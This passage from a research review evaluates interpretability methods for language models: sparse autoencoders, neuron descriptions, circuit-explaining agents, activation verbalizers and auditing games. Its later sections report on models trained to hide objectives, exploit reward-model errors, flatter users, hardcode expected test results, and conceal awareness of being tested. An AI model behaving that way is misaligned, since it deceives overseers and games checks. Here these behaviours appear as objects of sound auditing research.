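| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

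The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, while the editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the directions already reflected some of what the model had learned. With directions drawn uniformly at random instead, the frozen decoder's probing score was 0.669.

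Across all three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a difference that was not significant may still be real.

Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak test of these scores, because the encoder is still trained. Freezing the encoder is a better test. Probing accuracy was then 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which is about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Some random latents look meaningful, including one that responded to words for kindness and other good qualities in people, but the interpretability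 score clearly distinguishes the frozen-encoder SAE from a trained one.

The editing scores have a different problem, which is that an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others, and such an edit would never do the first and always do the second. On Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen SAE scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. The gap was similarly small on Gemma's layer 19. These small gaps probably mean that neither kind of SAE could edit the model well on these two layers.

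Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen TopK SAEs also stayed competitive, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to language models. But they based this conclusion on scores that they consider unable to detect learned features, so a TopK SAE could have recovered many of Gemma's features without the scores showing it.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

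A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Suppose r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it. Training can then move the direction to

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They take this to mean that soft-frozen directions cannot align with features beyond chance. The calculation rules out a direction that points straight at the feature, but not one that leans strongly towards it. If four latents with unrelated starting directions lean this strongly towards the feature, the random parts of their directions partly cancel,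 and the sum of the directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, again on Gemma's layer 12. The second column gives the closest that a direction can get to a feature perpendicular to its starting point:

| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Possible similarity to the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
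|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

They emphasise how little probing and editing decline as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95. But going from 0.95 to fully frozen directions lowers the explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430 and the editing score from 0.681 to 0.562. Small learned changes to the directions therefore have large effects, and the soft-frozen SAE is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one. Its editing score still shows that an SAE can do well on this test without directions that closely match individual features.

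### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model and trained the SAEs normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start. In a third, they used the model's weights from before training.

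The control was the trained model with new random numbers as input each time a token appeared, so that the same token never had the same input twice. Its interpretability scores were close to chance. The random models scored much closer to the trained model with its normal input, especially when the models were larger, and several other common measures of SAE quality showed a similar pattern.

Their explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights can preserve. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z is mostly zeros, then multiplying by random weights W gives

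Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a rare word such as "serendipitous", much as the probe could tell words apart in the untrained BERT. In experiments with small artificial networks, random layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish how much each effect contributed in the language models.

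Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, with little change from layer to layer. They conclude that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one. Given the difference in token variety, they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

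Researchers made similar points in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on LessWrong. One reply attributes the similar scores to latents for single tokens, which are the easiest to describe and predict. In another, the commenter calls the result a problem with how people evaluate SAEs and bets that the latents from random networks are much worse. The discussion also quotes a control experiment from Anthropic's first SAE paper (2023). In a one-layer model with random weights, Anthropic's researchers found many single-token latents but could not make much sense of the others.

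### What the similar scores can mean

The evidence does not support the conclusion that SAE features are meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested SAEs on matching corresponding terms. A random encoder with the same width and sparsity as the trained one gave worse results than the plain activations on every main test. On three biomedical tests, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one, on a scale where 1 means that the right match always came first. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The artificial data do show that an SAE can miss most features, which is a good reason not to treat its latents as a complete list.

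Heap and colleagues' results fit well with the idea that the structure of the data makes random directions interpretable. Scores fell to near chance when they removed the consistent link between a word and the numbers representing it. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the data the way words are.

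This explanation does not directly apply to the frozen SAEs, because Gemma and Llama were fully trained. A random encoder run on their activations may respond to something the model has learned. Some of the 73,728 random latents will also correlate with any given concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out.

The remaining conclusion, that the scores do not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, holds for some scores more than others. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used image models, some measures clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one, but another gave the untrained SAE a higher score. When *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed how the encoder compares activations with its latents, probing accuracy rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, while reconstruction and an interpretability score based on a language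 model hardly changed. So probing can reveal large differences between SAEs that the other two scores do not reveal.

Chanin checked several scores on 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. Scores from probing with one latent had a correlation of 0.70 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. Probing with 16 latents gave an accuracy above 0.99 on single features for almost every SAE, although the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also measured how much the scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE. For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' summary is smaller than that, though they averaged several runs.

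Chanin could not check the interpretability or causal editing scores this way. Causal editing requires a real language model to intervene on. The interpretability score requires text, but the planted features are random directions that do not correspond to anything a language model could describe.

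## Language models that write and grade explanations

The interpretability score for SAEs comes from an earlier method for explaining single neurons, in which a language model writes a description and then helps to grade it. Researchers have since used language models for larger tasks, such as planning and running experiments on a circuit or turning activations directly into prose. In each case, the explainer is itself an opaque network trained on a large amount of text. It may produce a correct explanation from what it learned in its own training, without using any evidence from the network it is supposed to explain.

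### Predicting a neuron's activations from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their method, now known as simulation scoring, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
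2. GPT-4 reads the description and some excerpts without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

Suppose a neuron is active only on the token "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The results for two excerpts might look like this:

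| Excerpt | Real activations | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|
| in 2000 we moved | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 |
| in 2001 we left | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 |

The correlation across these eight tokens is 0.65. But if the second excerpt were "they sold the house", with no year in it, every prediction would be right and the correlation would be 1.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use the two years to show that a description can get a perfect score and still be inaccurate. The score is based on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, also warns that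 simulation scoring favours descriptions that are too broad.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the high-scoring descriptions in two stricter ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences about things each description covers, and the researchers searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron was active. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of what the neurons responded to. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

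The descriptions did contain information. On a measure that combines the two percentages, they averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with neurons at random. But this measure correlated at −0.1 with GPT-4's score. All 300 of GPT-4's scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Even so, a researcher could not have used the score to pick the most reliable of these descriptions.

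The second test checked whether the neurons affect the output. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with their values from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their high-scoring descriptions had about as little effect as random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect. OpenAI had acknowledged that its descriptions capture only how a neuron's activations correlate with the text, not the neuron's later effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less compute, one of which measures the effects of intervening on a feature.

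GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized a neuron's activations, so a description must contain some information about that neuron to do well in simulation scoring. Explanations of well-known circuits lack this safeguard because researchers have published how those circuits work.

### Agents compared with published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that other researchers had already found and explained. The circuits have 8 to 64 attention heads and include the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, a circuit for the same task in Pythia-160M, and one that tracks which object is in which box.

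The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, it listed three to five hypotheses about what a component does and chose experiments to test them. It could patch activations, look up which tokens an attention head attends to, or use the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It made about 14 such requests per component. Claude then sorted the components into clusters by function. To grade the results, GPT-5 read each description and picked the published description that best matched it.

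The agent's answers agreed fairly well with the experts' answers, but so did the answers of a simpler system, in which Claude wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to test its own ideas as an advantage, but comparing final answers doesn't measure that ability. The grading is also easier for some circuits than for others. For a circuit that compares numbers, GPT-5 had only two published descriptions to choose from, so it could often have picked the right one by luck.

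Some of the published answers are doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 excerpts of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The earlier researchers were studying name completion, not general text, so their label may describe what the head does in that task. But an agent that accurately reported the mixed pattern could lose marks.

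A more serious problem is that the models may have memorised the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and gave the published function of each group. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit, and a judge that has memorised the published answer may too readily accept a vague description as a match. Memorisation was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, did not use the published terms in most of its descriptions, and still gave imperfect answers. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude did not say it knew the published findings, but it could guess a similar algorithm without running an experiment.

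To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with noise:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy on the name-completion circuit barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once the noise level, α, was above 0.7. Noise would not have affected its accuracy if it were only reciting the published findings, so it must have used its evidence.

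The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one name, and shuffling moves this value to another word. At α = 0.6, the right name still gets about 0.36 and the wrong word about 0.54. A single result is misleading, but over ten prompts the right name keeps coming up while the wrong word varies. The agent could have worked out the pattern this way or filled the gaps from memory. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and memory may also have helped Claude interpret the clean results.

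### Swapping the weights of two attention heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs neither published answers nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

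distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap moves the model's predicted probabilities for the next token.

They then scored each set of clusters by its average silhouette. For one head, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the silhouette is 0.33. If the head is closer to another cluster than to its own, the silhouette is negative. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

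| Circuit | Random clusters | Experts | Agent | Fixed results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's clusters were better than random ones on every circuit but clearly worse than the experts' on three of them. On four circuits, clusterings with higher silhouettes also tended to agree more with the experts. However, the measure doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every cluster wrongly would get full marks. Swapping may also underrate some good clusters, since two heads in different layers could do the same job on information that the model encodes differently in each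 layer.

Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by testing their agent on networks trained to follow known programs.

### How activation verbalizers work

An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. Patchscopes, one of the earlier methods, usually requires no training. A researcher runs the target model on some text and patches its activation for the last token into a second prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about a country's currency. The verbalizer, often a copy of the target, then completes the sentence.

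LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which a hidden instruction tells the target to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate. The verbalizer receives the activations and a question about the assistant's tone, and the instruction determines the correct answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. Besides the questions about instructions, their oracles learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place where an activation came from. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

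h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The added vector has the same length as h, so activations of different sizes all have a similar influence.

All this training requires questions with known answers, which limits what it can cover. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two language models together. The verbalizer V writes a description of an activation h. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

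L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

As with SAEs, the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the target, but the verbalizer writes nonsense without initial training. The researchers first ask Claude to guess what a language model might be thinking about as it reads a piece of text, then train both models on these guesses. This training brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable or true.

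### How the developers validated natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several kinds of evidence, mostly from Claude Opus 4.6. On five tests with known answers, the explanations generally became more informative during training, although accuracy on a classification task rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers say that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all five, so they use these tests to compare autoencoders, not to show that the method is uniquely useful.

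They also checked whether the two models were using a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. If so, rewriting a description would ruin the reconstruction, but paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French did little harm.

Another test changed the meaning of a description while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model.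 It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a direction for "mouse" might work whatever the model had been planning.

The most ambitious claim is that the explanations can reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

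The verbalizer could produce the same pattern by recovering the prompt from the activation and detecting on its own that the prompt looked like an exam question. This would also explain why the explanations mentioned tests less often, or no more often, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It is harder to explain another experiment this way, in which the researchers kept the prompts the same but pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The number of flagged responses rose and fell accordingly. The verbalizer therefore responds to something in the activations besides the prompt, but this experiment does not show how often its spontaneous mentions of a test are correct.

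The explanations also contain many false claims about the text, such as invented quotations. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and not to trust individual claims. They found these patterns in claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's thinking.

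### Answering the questions from the input text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers do better than a model that never sees the activations. They used a common test with six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies and the constellations that stars belong to. The target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States. The verbalizer receives the activations and has to name the currency. In the input-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model reads the text and the question. These are the average accuracies:

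| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer tuned on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the baseline. The verbalizer needs information from the activations to tell which country the text mentions, but it can then supply the currency from its own knowledge. A correct answer therefore does not show that the target's activations contained the currency.

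Li and colleagues then tested whether activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work like this. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it produced in Llama's layer 15. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, and its accuracy again averaged 0.64. This method did better than the tuned verbalizer on foods and their countries (0.59 against 0.45) and worse on athletes and their sports (0.76 against 0.84). The experiment shows that recovering the text would be enough to pass the test, but it does not prove that verbalizers do this.

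The problem is the same as with the published circuits. Claude could name the heads of the GPT-2 circuit before running an experiment, and Llama could name a country's currency before reading an activation. A right answer passes the tests wherever it comes from, so an explainer can pass by using what it already knows. The evaluation is circular because a researcher who takes a pass as evidence about the target has to assume that the explainer, itself an opaque model, got its answer from the target.

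### Facts that only one of the models has learned

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. They trained the target on biographies of these people but did not train the verbalizer on them. Then they gave the target a text with a person's name and asked the verbalizer about the attributes. The dataset has three versions, and the table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama:

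| Attributes | Input text only | Tuned verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Made-up words for made-up people | 0 | 0 |

When the attributes are typical, a model can guess much of the answer from the name. Shuffling the attributes makes such guesses useless, and the verbalizer's accuracy fell almost to zero. When the verbalizer read activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

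In a reversed test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on made-up people whom the target had never encountered, so the target's activations could not contain the answers. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have scored zero. The tuned verbalizer was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of the correct answers could be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in their larger set of made-up people. Still, a user would have received confident statements about knowledge that the target did not have.

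These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers are more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled-attributes test with activation oracles. They had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before those models learned about the invented people. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

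The oracles could not have learned the answers in training or found them in the input text, so the improvement is evidence that they can read some of what a target has learned. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what those models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the models did not store these facts robustly, because the models' accuracy fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. They also warn that the oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they can recover the input text.

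### Good reconstructions from false statements

The training score for natural language autoencoders has a related weakness, which is that false descriptions can score well. If a verbalizer wrote "the text is about dogs" whenever the text was about cats, and vice versa, the reconstructor could learn the swap and recover the activations perfectly. Paraphrasing the descriptions would not reveal the swap, because the paraphrases would still name the wrong animal. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

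The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* came close to this extreme case. Its authors trained two autoencoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After the full training, another Claude model checked their statements against the text:

| Starting guesses | Fraction of variance explained | True statements |
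|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two scores are almost the same, although one autoencoder produced about ten times as many true statements as the other. In the normal version, the share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training stage, while reconstruction improved.

One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the last word, reached 0.67. The rest of an explanation may therefore contribute little to the score. In other runs, Claude praised ancient Carthage in every guess, and training removed nearly all of this praise. So training removes useless content that takes up space, but it provides little incentive to correct a false statement.

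The model was small, and the researchers used a fifth of the usual number of documents. They cite much better figures for the autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Opus 4.6, with 64% of thematic statements true, 28% of statements about named people or things, and 24% of details. But that autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), which is another sign that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the statements are true.

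Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish a good explanation from a slightly altered one. In all 320 comparisons, the explanation of an activation gave a closer reconstruction than an explanation from a different conversation. Denamganaï then changed one claim in an explanation to something absent from the conversation. The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing (standard error 6.7 points). The test assumes that the original explanation is true, which is generous because these explanations contain many false statements.

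### Controls, and what defenders of verbalizers reply

The input-only baseline is the easiest control to add, but its result depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence that the descriptions bring out knowledge that Qwen has but does not report, though a verbalizer could instead have recovered the writer's style from the activations and drawn the conclusion itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either input. The descriptions may therefore help a small model but add little for an auditor with a stronger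 one.

A stronger control uses facts that only the target has learned and that nobody can guess from the input. The test should also include facts the target lacks, because a verbalizer that gets these right must be using its own knowledge. Li and colleagues also suggest finding inputs on which the verbalizer and the target naturally give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. For agents, the equivalent controls are secretly shuffled experimental results and circuits that have no published explanation.

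Defenders of natural language autoencoders reply that a verbalizer that answers questions has more ways to succeed without interpreting the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an autoencoder's descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, while many of the training texts are longer, so its verbalizer cannot simply copy out the input. It also receives only one activation and no question. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, but an unprompted mention of Russian must have another source. The researchers concede that the verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation contains, and that its descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word.

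Others have changed the training. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a language model rewards true statements about the text and penalises false ones. This made the statements much more accurate, with no meaningful loss on most of their other tests. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by how well it predicts the whole range of activations that could fit it, instead of a single one. This limited the growth of false statements in three families of models. Both studies checked statements only against the text, so they could have missed false claims about the model's reasoning.

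More training on reconstruction does not reliably help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving. They also got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

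The developers' strongest defence is that the explanations are useful in practice. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it, and even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The explanations only had to suggest a hypothesis, which the researchers could check against the training data. Such successes do not show how often a suggestion will be right. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that neither autoencoders nor activation oracles helped an investigator predict how changes to a prompt would affect naturally occurring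 behaviour.

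## Language models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a secret behaviour, then test how often an investigator who doesn't know the secret can find it, with and without a particular tool. A model built for this purpose is called a model organism. The ground truth is weaker than in a network trained to follow a known program, because the researchers know what the model does but not how its weights produce it.

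In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams of people looked for a language model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. The teams had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so their success does not show how much any one technique helped. The same people also cannot repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

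### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent that can repeat the game as often as needed. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. Many then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

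The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, may use one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess describes that behaviour. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an agent that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would succeed on 8 of the 56 models without examining any. However, the researchers did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so the agent can correctly describe one of those and have that guess marked wrong.

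The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. In the best one, a second language model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

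An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low score may therefore reflect the tool, the agent or the way the two were combined.

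The success of honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations, depends heavily on its implementation. The original version lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have and sent the agent after false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version that uses a new dataset to find the direction. On the models trained on documents, the rebuilt version succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% for the original.

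Researchers also need to check that a fine-tuned model shows the planted behaviour. AuditBench includes smaller versions of its models, based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against two criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed, so an investigator who reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might have been fairly accurate.

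### When the model gives the answer away

Honesty steering changes a model's activations, but the investigator still gets text written by the model. The plain-text tool needs no access to the activations, and its success rates on the same two groups of models were 87% and 83%, about as good as the rebuilt steering tool's. So the steering result is little evidence that access to the activations revealed anything investigators could not have learned by prompting the model.

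Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. If an investigator can find a behaviour by prompting the model, an internal tool's apparent success may only mean that it drew the answer out in another way. They also prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's behaviour that the investigator has seen, V any explanation the model has given, and W the output of the internal tool. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y, then

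0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The mutual information I measures only what the tool's output adds to the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output adds nothing, the best possible accuracy stays the same. The proof has two steps. First, the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average amount by which the tool's output shifts the probability of a "yes". Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift in terms of I.

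Suppose a model recommends buying a car if it is used. In the investigator's examples, every used car happens to have a cloth interior and every new car a leather one, so "buy if used" and "buy if cloth" fit equally well. The investigator then predicts the model's recommendations for another set of cars, in which all four combinations of condition and interior are equally common. The two rules agree on half of these cars, and the investigator has to guess on the rest, so the best accuracy the investigator can expect is 75%.

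If the model truthfully explains that it chose the car because the car was used, accuracy rises to 100% and an internal tool can't improve it. If the model gives no explanation, a tool that identifies the right field raises accuracy by 25 points. The information is then ½ × ln 2, or about 0.35, and the bound is √0.173, or about 42 points, so the bound holds here but is far from tight.

The bound also assumes a perfect investigator. A real investigator may overlook a pattern in the examples, so a tool can improve the result just by drawing attention to that pattern, without adding any information.

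### A hidden rule and three kinds of explanation

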